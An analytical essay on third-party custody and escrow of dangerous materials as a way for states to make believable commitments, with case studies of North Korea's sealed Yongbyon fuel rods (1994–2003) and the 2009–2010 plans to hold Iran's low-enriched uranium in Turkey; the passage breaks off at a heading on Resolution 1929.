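# Third-party custody of dangerous materials as assurance, from Iran's uranium export to Syria's chemical weapons removal

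## What outside custody is and why states use it

In outside custody, the owner of a dangerous material gives physical control of it to someone else so that other states can believe the owner's promise not to use it. The material may be uranium that could go into a bomb, the ingredients of a nerve agent, or a stock of virus. Researchers have recently proposed similar arrangements for the chips and files behind advanced AI systems.

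The depositor is the state or company that gives up control of the material. The custodian, which may be another state, an international body or a firm, holds it. The counterparty is the state or group of states whose fears the arrangement addresses. Custody becomes escrow when the parties agree beforehand on the conditions for returning the material to the depositor or forfeiting it. A release condition is an event that obliges the custodian to return, destroy or hand over the material.

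### The commitment problem

A state that promises to leave a stockpile alone may later benefit from breaking that promise. Its rivals can foresee this and may act before it does.

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments in a dispute should nearly always have some settlement available that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why they may fail to reach it. The first is private information. Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that others do not, and they have reasons to misstate them. The second is the commitment problem. Two states may be unable to agree on a bargain they would both like because at least one would have an incentive to renege, and no authority above them can enforce it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to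 shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of the first betrayal may not survive to retaliate.

The same trouble can arise between states that understand each other's motives perfectly. To illustrate Fearon's model with invented figures, suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values a benefit one-tenth less for every year it is delayed, so the whole stream is worth 10. The winner of a war would keep all of it permanently. State A is growing stronger, so State B would win a war today with probability 0.7 but from next year with probability only 0.4. A war would do B damage worth 2 in either case. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If B waits, the most A can offer this year is everything, worth 1. From next year A will press its advantage until B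 is only just willing to accept the terms, which leaves B with what it would get by fighting then, 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, or 1.8 at this year's value. Waiting is worth at most 2.8, so B attacks, less from fear of a future attack than from fear of the peace it would have to accept. A would gladly promise to be moderate later, but B has no reason to believe it.

If A instead hands over whatever was going to make it stronger, B's odds stay at 0.7. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to B, against 5 for attacking, so B can hold off. Fearon makes the general point that a rising state can have an incentive to transfer away the sources of its new strength, if it can do so reliably, because it may avoid an attack. This is close to the whole theoretical case for custody, and most of the practical difficulty is in making the transfer reliable.

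Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power are the common mechanism behind preventive wars, attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things, such as strategic territory, that would make the winner stronger. Custody can most plainly change the speed of such a shift. A state with a large stock of enriched uranium at home might produce the material for a bomb in weeks. Without the stock, it still has its engineers and machines, but it needs longer, which gives its rivals time to respond.

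Powell also describes a separate route to war, in which a state fights because arming indefinitely to deter a threat would cost more than fighting one war to try to eliminate it. Custody plausibly helps there too, since a state can spend less on guarding against a rival whose stockpile is abroad.

### Lowering the gain and adding a loss

Custody can reduce a depositor's incentive to cheat in two ways. It lowers the gain from cheating, because the depositor would have to rebuild its stockpile. It can also add a loss, if the depositor forfeits collateral (something of value) by breaking its promise. The collateral need not be the dangerous material itself.

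The idea of collateral between enemies is very old. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) suggested that where there is no good faith and no court to enforce a contract, negotiators might take advice from the underworld and from ancient despotisms. Ancient rulers exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass to show that it wasn't poisoned, and met in public places to make a massacre harder. Three decades later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling counted these practices among the forerunners of modern confidence-building measures and the hotline.

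Economists applied the idea to trade. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) distinguished commitments, which are reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, from threats, which are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage. A firm that posts a bond before its supplier builds a specialised factory is making a commitment in this sense.

Patell and Guest (2026) make a similar distinction in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Some measures impose a loss that the state recovers by keeping its word. Others, which they call foreclosure guarantees, make it difficult or impossible to break the promise. A stockpile in foreign hands can do some of both, though how much of each varies widely between arrangements.

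### How large the deposit must be

Raub's survey of the theory, *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009), starts from the simplest case, in which one party must decide whether to trust another who would profit from abusing that trust. If the second party posts a deposit that it is certain to lose by cheating, the deposit deters cheating when that party values it more than the extra profit.

Forfeiture is seldom certain between states. Inspectors may miss the violation, or the custodian may lose its nerve. Write G for what the depositor gains by breaking the promise rather than keeping it, q for the probability that forfeiture follows, and K for the value of the deposit to the depositor. For a depositor that weighs gains and losses by their averages, the deposit deters when

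q × K > G, or K > G / q.

If breaking the promise gains 100 and forfeiture follows with probability q = 0.8, the deposit must be worth more than 100 / 0.8 = 125. If q drops to 0.5, the figure rises to 200. If custody has also removed the material, so that cheating gains only 40, a deposit worth a little over 50 is enough at the original probability. Removal may also raise q, because getting back to a weapon would take longer and give inspectors more chances to notice.

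A bigger deposit can keep even an honest depositor out of an agreement. In Raub's fuller model, a depositor that behaves honestly may still lose its deposit through bad luck. Suppose an honest depositor has a 0.1 chance of losing it, through a false alarm or a political quarrel. Cheating then adds only 0.7 to the probability of loss, so the deposit must exceed about 143 to deter cheating. With a deposit that size, an honest depositor can expect to lose about 14 by taking part, so it will join only if the agreement brings it more than that.

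It also matters who values the deposit. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, pointed out that a holder who wants the deposit may contrive a breach to keep it. For example, a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage does better to send the ugly one, because the holder has less reason to keep her. In commerce there is also a reason to choose a deposit the holder values, since a supplier left with a useless factory wants compensation, and a deposit worthless to the supplier provides none. Between hostile states the fear of seizure probably matters more, which favours deposits that are valuable to the depositor and of little use to anyone else.

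The custodian can also be a weak point. Schelling imagines a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. The bet seems to commit the buyer to that limit, but the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. Schelling's remedy is to make the third party hard to reach, or to place bets with many people. For custody, this suggests using a custodian whom neither side can easily bribe or coerce, or several custodians who must all agree.

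Patell and Guest list three further difficulties with escrow:

- A depositor can behave well until the deposit comes home and break its promise the next day. One answer is a deposit that can stay abroad indefinitely while its owner goes on using it, and they suggest AI chips that the owner operates remotely.
- The right size is hard to fix in advance. If the technology in question makes the depositor much richer or stronger, a deposit that looked enormous at signing may come to look trivial.
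- A depositor strong enough to threaten its rivals may also be strong enough to take the deposit back by force. The custodian can reduce this risk by standing ready to destroy what it holds.

### Uranium and chemical precursors

How much custody lowers the gain from cheating depends on how hard the material is to replace.

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share, usually by passing uranium in gas form through a long series of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent. Uranium is classed as low-enriched (LEU) below 20 percent and highly enriched (HEU) at 20 percent or above. Weapons designers generally want about 90 percent.

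Most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb has already been done in a stock of reactor-grade uranium at 3.5 percent, and nearly all of it in a stock at 20 percent. In natural uranium, 7 of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235. If we assume for simplicity that none of those 7 are lost, a plant must remove 800 of the other atoms to reach 3.5 percent, another 165 to reach 20 percent, and only 27 more to reach 90 percent.

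Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. It covers only the uranium; building a usable weapon takes longer. Breakout time depends on the number and quality of the centrifuges and on the size and enrichment of the stock that feeds them, so removing the stock lengthens it even if the state keeps all its centrifuges. A state can also lower the enrichment of its stock by mixing it with less enriched uranium, a process called down-blending. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, can measure the result.

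A chemical arsenal may consist largely of tanks of precursors, the chemicals used to make toxic agents, because some armies have stored the final ingredients separately and planned to combine them only shortly before use. Many precursors also have ordinary uses in industries such as pesticides and plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, lists chemicals according to their danger and their peaceful uses, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the destruction of arsenals. A state that gives up its precursors loses a real capability, but if it keeps its chemists and can find willing suppliers, it may rebuild with less conspicuous equipment than an enrichment programme needs.

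### Four forms of custody

The lightest form is sealing in place. The material stays on the depositor's territory under seals and cameras, and inspectors check that nobody has touched it. Sealing makes it more likely that others will learn of a violation, but it hardly reduces the gain from cheating, because the depositor can cut a seal in minutes and have the material at once.

Storage abroad puts a border between the depositor and the material. The depositor can keep legal ownership, and the parties can agree on the conditions for the material's return. This form of custody suits escrow best because the material is out of the depositor's reach but still has value that the depositor can lose.

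In a sale or exchange, the depositor gives up ownership as well as custody and receives money or a less dangerous substitute. In 2015, for example, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and received natural uranium in return. The recipient has no obligation to return the material, so a depositor that changes its mind must produce it again.

Destruction is the most permanent option. Plants can burn chemical agents or break them down into industrial waste, as happened to the chemical weapons that Syria declared in 2013. Down-blending uranium is less permanent, since a state that still has centrifuges can enrich it again. Destruction does the most to reduce what a state could gain by cheating with that particular stock, but it leaves the depositor nothing to forfeit, or to reclaim if the counterparty later breaks its side of the bargain.

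### Questions to ask of any arrangement

The forms overlap in practice, and an agreement can mix them. Six questions bring out the differences that matter for incentives.

- Who owns the material? An owner can demand it back or sell it, and a state may agree to part with possession long before it agrees to part with title.
- Where does it lie? Distance and the custodian's defences decide whether the depositor could simply take it.
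- Who can release it? A custodian acting alone may give way to pressure. A rule that requires everyone's consent can trap the material after the depositor has met its obligations.
- Can anyone reverse the transfer, and how quickly? The relevant time includes making a replacement as well as bringing the original home.
- What does the depositor receive in return, and when? Raub notes that where both parties can cheat, both can post hostages. A depositor that ships its stock first and waits for sanctions relief later has given a hostage without receiving one.
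- What did the depositor never declare? A declaration is a state's own account of what it holds, and inspectors check against it.

The last question is part of Fearon's other problem, private information, which custody alone cannot solve. Handing over a stockpile should reveal something about a state's intentions, because a state that wants only reactor fuel loses little by the transfer, while a state that wants a bomb loses a great deal. But a hidden reserve makes that inference unreliable. If a state ships nine-tenths of its material and hides the rest, and the hidden tenth is enough for one weapon, it may still gain almost as much from cheating as before.

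## North Korea's reactor fuel, sealed but left in place, 1994–2003

For eight years, IAEA inspectors watched over about 8,000 rods of used reactor fuel in a pool at Yongbyon, a nuclear site some 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. North Korea owned the rods throughout. They were to leave the country later, but North Korea expelled the inspectors first and almost certainly turned the rods into material for bombs.

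The dangerous material in the spent fuel was plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. A state can obtain it for weapons by dissolving the fuel and separating the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing, which requires no enrichment plant. Yongbyon had a small 5-megawatt-electric reactor that could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, and a reprocessing plant that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

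*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1997), a report by Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office, gives an estimate of about 25 kilograms for the plutonium in the rods, and other estimates ran up to 30. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), the CIA thought this was enough for five or six weapons, on top of the one or possibly two that North Korea might already have. That assumes about 5 kilograms per weapon. The first nuclear test, in 1945, used about 6 kilograms, and at the IAEA's threshold of 8 the rods would hold enough for three or four weapons.

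### The plutonium nobody could account for

The crisis began with the one or two earlier weapons. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and produced about 62 grams. May, Braun and colleagues explain in *Verifying the Agreed Framework* (2001) that inspectors tested this claim by wiping dust from surfaces in the reprocessing plant. One form of plutonium decays into americium with a half-life of 14 years, so the ratio of the two shows roughly how long ago the plutonium was separated. The dust pointed to three rounds of separation, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. May and colleagues thought there might be as much as 10 kilograms of undeclared plutonium.

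North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It suspended that decision in June. In May 1994 it quickly unloaded the reactor without letting inspectors record where in the core each rod had been. The IAEA might have used that record to work out whether this was the reactor's first load of fuel, as North Korea claimed, or whether an earlier load had already been removed to extract its plutonium.

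Former President Carter's visit to Pyongyang in June 1994 defused the crisis, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva that October.

### The bargain

Under the *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994*, as reproduced by the IAEA (1994), the United States would arrange for North Korea to receive two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year until the first reactor was ready. North Korea would freeze its existing reactors and plants within a month, let the IAEA monitor the freeze, and eventually dismantle the frozen facilities. In a separate letter, *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use the "full powers" of the presidency to get the new reactors financed and built.

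The provision on the rods was a single sentence under which the two sides would find a way to store them safely during construction and then dispose of them without reprocessing in North Korea. It did not specify a date, destination or custodian.

The timing came a year later, in a supply agreement between North Korea and the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the consortium that the United States, South Korea and Japan had created to build the reactors. The US Information Agency distributed a White House summary of it, *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995). Together with GAO's account of the annexes, it gives this order of events:

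| Stage of the new reactors | What North Korea had to do |
|---|---|
| Construction under way | Keep the old plants frozen and the rods in storage |
| A "significant portion" complete, but no key nuclear components delivered | Satisfy the IAEA about all its nuclear material, past and present |
| Key components for the first reactor begin to arrive | Start sending the rods abroad |
| First reactor complete | Finish sending the rods abroad and start dismantling the old plants |
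| Second reactor complete | Finish dismantling |

Each side therefore kept what the other most wanted until both could start handing it over together. This protected North Korea from giving up its best bargaining chip for a promise, and it protected KEDO from delivering nuclear parts to a state with undeclared plutonium. But the fuel rods were less secure than the reactor components, because the rods would stay in North Korea, a short drive from a reprocessing plant, while the components would stay outside the country until the exchange.

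### Canning the rods

The rods needed repackaging before long-term storage because their magnesium-alloy cladding corrodes quickly in water. Operators usually reprocess such fuel soon after it leaves the reactor for the same reason, which gave North Korea an argument for reprocessing. Vice Foreign Minister Kim Gye Gwan was still using it in 2004, when he told American visitors that reprocessing had been the only way to keep the rods safe.

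The US Department of Energy expected to clean the pool and package the fuel for $10.2 million. According to GAO, North Korea's water-treatment system had failed on its first day, and the rods sat in untreated water for more than six months. While the American team waited for money and permission to enter the country, the layer of corroded sludge at the bottom of the pool grew from about one inch to as much as six. The team had to bring in more than 200 tons of equipment and supplies through Beijing, and work stopped for two months after a North Korean submarine entered South Korean waters in 1996. By April 1997, the project had received $25.8 million and packed three-quarters of the rods. The department hoped to finish that August, but the work lasted until June 2000.

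Four hundred stainless-steel canisters each held 20 fuel rods in inert gas, and locking plates kept the canisters under water. IAEA inspectors fitted seals and other devices to the storage building. The IAEA also kept at least two inspectors at Yongbyon at all times.

The canisters fitted inside a shipping cask from the same manufacturer, so by mid-2000 the rods were packed for shipping, but no government had agreed to take them or to pay for moving them. British Nuclear Fuels had told GAO that it could transport and reprocess the rods for $50 million to $100 million. Under its usual terms, the company would have returned the plutonium to the customer, and the State Department ruled that out.

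### Two locks on the exit

In 1997 GAO expected removal of the rods to begin between 2001 and 2004. A shortage of money for KEDO, slow negotiations, and the submarine incident delayed the reactors, and builders did not pour the first one's concrete until August 2002. By then, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), KEDO planned to deliver the first key components in mid-2005. The rods could not leave Yongbyon until those components arrived, so each year of construction delay kept them there another year.

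Even mid-2005 was optimistic, because North Korea first had to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear activities. The agency had calculated in 2000 that this would take three to four years, and North Korea would not discuss a programme of work. On that estimate, inspectors starting in January 2003 would have finished in 2006 or 2007. May and colleagues pointed out that a truthful accounting might also have revealed hidden plutonium and ended the agreement. North Korea therefore had a reason to stall at this step however fast the builders worked. The negotiators had delayed the removal of a known stock of plutonium until inspectors could resolve the harder question of whether there was more.

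May and colleagues noted in April 2001 that if North Korea expelled the inspectors, it would control any nuclear material left at Yongbyon, and that this was a reason to remove the material as soon as practicable. North Korea expelled the inspectors 20 months later.

### The breakdown, October 2002 to June 2003

- **16 October 2002.** The United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea later denied having one, and the two sides disputed what its officials had said.
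- **14 November.** KEDO suspended the oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment.
- **12 December.** North Korea announced the end of the freeze, citing the loss of the oil. It asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras and, as an IAEA (2002) report to the agency's board records, warned that it would otherwise act on its own.
- **21–24 December.** North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor, then those on the fuel pool, and then, on 23 and 24 December, those at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants. IAEA inspectors watched as they did so.
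- **27 December.** North Korea ordered the inspectors out. The IAEA (2002) scheduled their departure for 31 December.
- **January to June 2003.** North Korea withdrew from the NPT. By its own account it began reprocessing in mid-January and had finished all 8,000 rods by the end of June.

Outsiders had to take that last claim largely on trust until 8 January 2004, when North Korea let a small American delegation into Yongbyon. The group included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In his Senate testimony, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, Hecker (2004) said that the locking plates were gone and many canisters stood open under a thin sheet of ice. When he remarked that some were still closed, his hosts let him choose one to be opened, and it was empty. They also handed him a glass jar, heavy and slightly warm, that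 they said held 200 grams of plutonium metal.

Hecker could not confirm that the metal was plutonium, that it came from these rods, or that the plant had run in 2003. But the numbers he heard are consistent. At the stated rate of 375 kilograms of uranium a day, the plant would need about 133 days to process 50 tonnes of fuel, and North Korea claimed to have taken about 165. Hecker thought it possible that the rods were in storage elsewhere, though this would have been a serious health hazard.

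KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December 2003 and ended the project in May 2006. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. The plutonium very probably came from Yongbyon, but no public evidence proves which batch was used.

### How much warning the seals gave

The seals and cameras allowed the IAEA to learn within a day or so that North Korea was opening the pool, and the agency made this public. The time this warning gave can be estimated from North Korea's own figures. Fifty tonnes of fuel with 25 kilograms of plutonium contains half a gram per kilogram, so a plant working at the stated rate would separate about 0.19 kilograms a day. Ignoring losses, it would have 6 kilograms, enough for one bomb, after 32 days of operation, about eight weeks after the seals were cut. In those weeks the IAEA's board passed a resolution calling on North Korea to cooperate,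 but nobody stopped the reprocessing.

If the rods had been sent abroad, North Korea would have had to start again with fresh fuel. It restarted the reactor in February 2003, and a year of operation would have produced about 6 kilograms of plutonium, which would still have had to be separated from the fuel. Getting enough for the first new bomb would have taken more than a year instead of eight weeks, and accumulating 25 kilograms would have taken more than four years. Any plutonium hidden before 1992 would have been available either way.

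North Korea also had little left to lose by cutting the seals. KEDO had stopped the oil in response to the suspected enrichment programme, before anyone had touched the rods, and relations were by then so bad that North Korea can hardly have expected to receive the reactors. The United States could reasonably argue that it should not keep supplying oil to a government it believed was cheating. But one set of benefits secured several promises, so punishing the breach of one removed much of the reason to keep the others.

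### The case for the freeze

Defenders of the agreement can point out that it kept the small reactor idle for eight years, in which it could have made up to 48 kilograms of plutonium. It also stopped work on two much larger reactors, which would have produced 56 and 220 kilograms a year, according to Hecker (2004) in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*. North Korean officials said that the smaller of these two had been within a year of completion in 1994. One year's output from it would have been about twice the plutonium in all 8,000 rods.

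The halt in construction of the larger reactor outlasted the agreement. When Hecker drove past that reactor in 2004, which was designed to produce about 56 kilograms of plutonium a year, he saw cracked concrete and corroded steel. He judged that North Korea could not raise its plutonium production much above 6 kilograms a year without a major construction project.

Defenders also reply that earlier removal was not available. A May 1996 defence of the agreement, published by the Federation of American Scientists (1996), stressed that the NPT required neither storing the rods nor eventually shipping them out. North Korea could lawfully have kept its spent fuel and even reprocessed it under inspection. In 1994 it had just unloaded the reactor and had a plant ready to reprocess the fuel, and sealing the fuel was much better than having it reprocessed.

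The reply is convincing for the early years, when the rods were not fit to ship. It is weaker for the 30 months between the end of canning in June 2000 and the cutting of the seals. May and colleagues thought that shipping would probably take only months once the preparations were complete, and the British price was small compared with a reactor project of more than $4 billion. To ship the rods in that period, the United States would have needed a willing recipient and a payment that North Korea valued enough to give them up before the reactor parts came, much as Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium in 2015. Whether North Korea would have sold at any price is unknown, and the schedule both sides had signed gave it no reason to name one.

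## The 2009 and 2010 plans to hold Iran's uranium abroad

Twice within eight months, Iran agreed in principle to send 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium abroad in return for fuel for a small research reactor, but Iran shipped no uranium under either plan. The fuel would take up to a year to make, and the United States wanted the uranium out of Iran during that year, so Iran would have had to give up its uranium before receiving the fuel. To make that acceptable, mediators proposed holding the uranium in escrow in Turkey.

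### A reactor short of fuel

The Tehran Research Reactor makes isotopes for medical use. The United States supplied it in 1967, when it ran on uranium enriched to 93 percent. Argentina later converted it to run on fuel enriched to 19.75 percent and supplied the load it began using in 1993. In June 2009, Iran wrote to the IAEA asking for help in getting more fuel. That October, a US official estimated that the existing load would last another year or year and a half, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iranian Response to LEU Fuel Deal Unclear*.

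Only Argentina and France could make fuel to the reactor's specifications. Argentina had fallen out with Iran in August over Iran's new defence minister, whom it wanted in connection with the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires. France refused to make the fuel unless at least 1,200 kg of LEU left Iran by the end of the year.

Iran had little civilian use for that LEU because its only power reactor, at Bushehr, already had a first load of Russian fuel. The Americans therefore hoped to learn something about Iran's intentions from its answer to the swap proposal. Iran had asked only to buy fuel. Celso Amorim, then Brazil's foreign minister, stressed this to Brazilian senators and told them that the swap was a Western idea (Senado Federal, *19ª Reunião Extraordinária da Comissão de Relações Exteriores e Defesa Nacional*, 2010).

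### The October 2009 proposal

Iran accepted the outline at a meeting in Geneva on 1 October 2009, and negotiators worked on the details in Vienna from 19 to 21 October. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs Spokesperson* (2009), the 1,200 kg would leave in a single shipment before the end of the year. Russia would enrich it further, France would turn it into fuel, and the fuel would go to Tehran.

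The IAEA's director general, Mohamed Elbaradei, had drafted the agreement to account for mutual distrust. He told the agency's board that the IAEA would take custody of the uranium until it came back as fuel, and that the United States, Russia and France would each commit to carrying out the deal (Elbaradei, 2009, *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed Elbaradei*). The three governments accepted the draft on 23 October, but Iran asked for more time.

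Estimates of this amount's share of Iran's stock vary with the date. The Arms Control Association put it at about 75 percent. A US official later put it at about 80 percent in a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on Nuclear Nonproliferation Efforts with Regard to Iran* (2010). It was 68 percent by the IAEA's count at the end of October.

### Who would go first

The United States and its partners required the uranium to leave Iran before the fuel arrived. In a simultaneous exchange, Iran would keep its whole stock in the country for the year or so it took to make the fuel, and could still call off the exchange at the end.

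Iran feared the opposite, that it would ship the uranium and never receive the fuel. During the Vienna talks, its ambassador to the IAEA raised an earlier dispute over Eurodif, a consortium with an enrichment plant in France. Iran had lent $1 billion towards the plant in the 1970s. After the 1979 revolution it stopped paying for fuel it no longer wanted and asked for its loan back. When it changed its mind and requested fuel for the Tehran reactor, France refused, because Iran was by then under Western sanctions.

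Politicians in Iran also opposed the proposal. Ali Larijani, the speaker of parliament, suspected it was a trick to take the uranium away. Mir Hossein Mousavi, who had lost that year's disputed presidential election, said the deal would ruin the work of thousands of scientists. Amorim believed that President Ahmadinejad had wanted the agreement. Iranian officials told him that Western boasts about how far the deal would set back their nuclear programme had added to the opposition.

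By late November, Iran was offering to exchange the LEU in two batches, handing over each when the matching fuel arrived. Until then it would place the uranium under IAEA custody, but only inside Iran. This resembled the arrangement at Yongbyon, where North Korea had needed only days to remove the seals. ElBaradei suggested shipping the LEU to a country that all sides trusted, such as Turkey, where it would stay under IAEA custody until Iran had its fuel. Turkey was willing, but Iran did not agree until the following May, on somewhat different terms.

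### The Tehran Declaration as an escrow contract

The foreign ministers of Iran, Turkey and Brazil signed the Tehran Declaration on 17 May 2010. Clauses five to eight of the Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2010) set out the escrow.

Under the fifth clause, Iran would deposit 1,200 kg of LEU in Turkey, where it would remain Iran's property. Iran and the IAEA could station observers to monitor it. Turkey would be the custodian, whereas ElBaradei had wanted the IAEA to hold the uranium on Turkish soil.

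The declaration's sixth clause gave Iran seven days to notify the IAEA of its agreement. If the "Vienna Group" of the United States, Russia, France and the IAEA responded positively, the two sides would work out a written agreement, including a specific commitment to deliver 120 kg of fuel. Until then the declaration was only an offer, because the governments that had to supply the fuel had not signed it.

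The seventh clause set the timetable. Once the Vienna Group committed itself, Iran would deposit the uranium within one month, and the group would deliver the fuel within one year. Iran had dropped its demand for a simultaneous exchange, the main obstacle since October.

Under the eighth clause, Turkey would return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally" at Iran's request if the provisions of the declaration "are not respected". The clause did not specify who would decide whether a breach had occurred. It covered the whole declaration, including the fourth clause, on refraining from "measures, actions and rhetorical statements" that would jeopardise Iran's nuclear rights. Iran could plausibly have cited new sanctions as grounds for recalling its uranium, even if the fuel was on schedule.

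The escrow secured the fuel suppliers' promise to Iran but gave the Vienna Group no matching protection. Iran would not forfeit the uranium if it enriched to a higher level or obstructed inspectors. The group's only assurance was that the uranium would be outside Iran for a while. This still helped, because a recall would be visible and the uranium would take time to return, but it made the deal depend heavily on how much uranium stayed in Iran.

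### A fixed deposit and a growing stock

Iran's centrifuges kept running throughout the negotiations. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) and two later reports in the same series, from the IAEA in February 2010 and the IAEA in May 2010, give Iran's total production of LEU:

| Date | LEU produced so far | Share that 1,200 kg represents | Left over after a 1,200 kg deposit |
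|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2009 | 1,763 kg | 68% | 563 kg |
| 29 January 2010 | 2,065 kg | 58% | 865 kg |
| 1 May 2010 | 2,427 kg | 49% | 1,227 kg |

These weights are for uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges, which is about two-thirds uranium. The declaration does not specify whether its 1,200 kg meant the gas or the uranium in it. It almost certainly meant the gas, because 1,200 kg of uranium would make about 1,775 kg of gas, more than Iran had produced by the end of October. By May 2010, the stock was slightly smaller than total production because Iran had fed about 172 kg into the centrifuges enriching uranium to 20 percent.

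The US official at the May briefing said the stock had roughly doubled since September, from 1,200 kg to over 2,400 kg. The starting figure is too low and contradicts the official's own statement that 1,200 kg had been about 80 percent of the stock. By the IAEA's figures, total production rose by 38 percent in the six months to May. But the amount that would stay in Iran after the deposit, which Iran could turn into a bomb, more than doubled.

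If a state has a stock S, makes r more each month and deposits a fixed amount D, it has S − D + r × t left at home after t months. After the deposit, Iran would have had 563 kg of uranium left at home at the end of October 2009, and it was making about 110 kg a month. The amount at home would have reached 1,200 kg after (1,200 − 563) / 110 ≈ 5.8 months, in late April 2010. *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran* (Crail, 2010) gives 1,200 kg as about enough for one weapon after further enrichment.

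The result does not depend on the shipping date. If Iran had sent the uranium to Russia on 31 December 2009, as France wanted, and kept its centrifuges running at the same rate, it would still have had about 1,227 kg at home on 1 May. The original proposal would have kept Iran below one bomb's worth for only about four months after the shipment. The US official said Iran would have needed about a year to build up enough LEU for one weapon again. Making 1,200 kg from nothing would have taken roughly that long, but Iran would have kept several hundred kilograms.

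Officials disagreed about how much LEU a bomb needs. Amorim told the senators that even a crude weapon would take at least 2,000 kg, in which case Iran would have needed about seven more months of production after May. The US official first called the remaining 1,227 kg "more than enough" for a bomb, then under questioning said it was enough for about one, on rough estimates. The American estimate looks more accurate, but only slightly. The 1,227 kg contained about 29 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA's threshold for a possible weapon is 25 kg, but enrichment always leaves some uranium-235 in the waste.

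A larger deposit would have solved this. Iran would have had to ship 1,864 kg in May 2010 to leave the same 563 kg in the country as under the October 2009 plan. But the size of the deposit was tied to the reactor's fuel needs, at roughly ten kilograms of LEU for each kilogram of fuel. The 120 kg of fuel on offer was already slightly more than Argentina's last delivery of 116 kg, so the Vienna Group would probably have had to offer Iran something other than fuel in return for the extra uranium.

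### Enrichment to 20 percent

On 9 February 2010 Iran began enriching some of its LEU to nearly 20 percent, saying that it needed fuel for the reactor. It could not yet make the fuel plates, and by 7 April it had collected only 5.7 kg of the more enriched uranium. But uranium at that level needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had said in February that Iran would stop the enrichment if other countries supplied the fuel. On the day of the Tehran Declaration, he said that the swap and the enrichment were unrelated and that the enrichment would continue. The US official asked what purpose it could now serve if the reactor's fuel was going to come from abroad. This objection is more damaging than the one about the size of the stock, because Iran could have met it without depriving the reactor of fuel.

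The United States also objected that the declaration affirmed Iran's right to enrich uranium, although the Security Council had ordered it to stop. At the UN Security Council's *6335th meeting* (2010), France's ambassador accused Iran of stalling so that it would have to export only a fraction of its uranium. Russia's ambassador was more supportive, saying that Russia had originated the swap and hoped to see it carried out. Even so, all three governments gave the IAEA the same paper of concerns about the declaration (IAEA, 2010).

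### The Brazilian and Turkish case

Brazil and Turkey replied that they had obtained what President Obama had asked for. On 20 April 2010, four weeks before the declaration, Obama had written to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. In the passage The Daily Signal reproduces, Obama recalled the offer to hold 1,200 kg of Iran's uranium "in escrow" in Turkey, to guarantee that Iran would get it back if the fuel did not arrive. He encouraged Brazil to "impress upon Iran the opportunity" this offered. He did not ask for more, although the IAEA had reported two months earlier that Iran had made over 2,000 kg, and he did not require Iran to stop enriching to 20 percent.

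Amorim said afterwards that nobody had told Brazil to drop the deal unless Iran stopped enriching to 20 percent. US officials answered that they had repeatedly raised the subject in person and had warned the Turks that 1,200 kg was no longer worth as much, and that the letter was never meant as negotiating instructions. They also pointed out that Brazil's UN ambassador had asked Iran's foreign minister about 20 percent enrichment at a dinner on 7 May.

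Brazil probably knew of the American worries. But Obama had named a quantity and a place of storage in his letter, and a mediator could reasonably treat those as the terms. He could easily have given a new figure. Brazil and Turkey had less reason to expect the deal to stop the sanctions. Diehl, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, notes that Obama also wrote in the letter that the United States would keep pursuing sanctions.

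Amorim also argued that if some country had simply sold Iran the fuel in 2009, Iran would have had no reason or pretext to enrich to 20 percent. Salehi's promise in February fits this argument, but his reversal in May counts against it. Such a sale would also have left all the LEU in Iran.

### Resolution 1929

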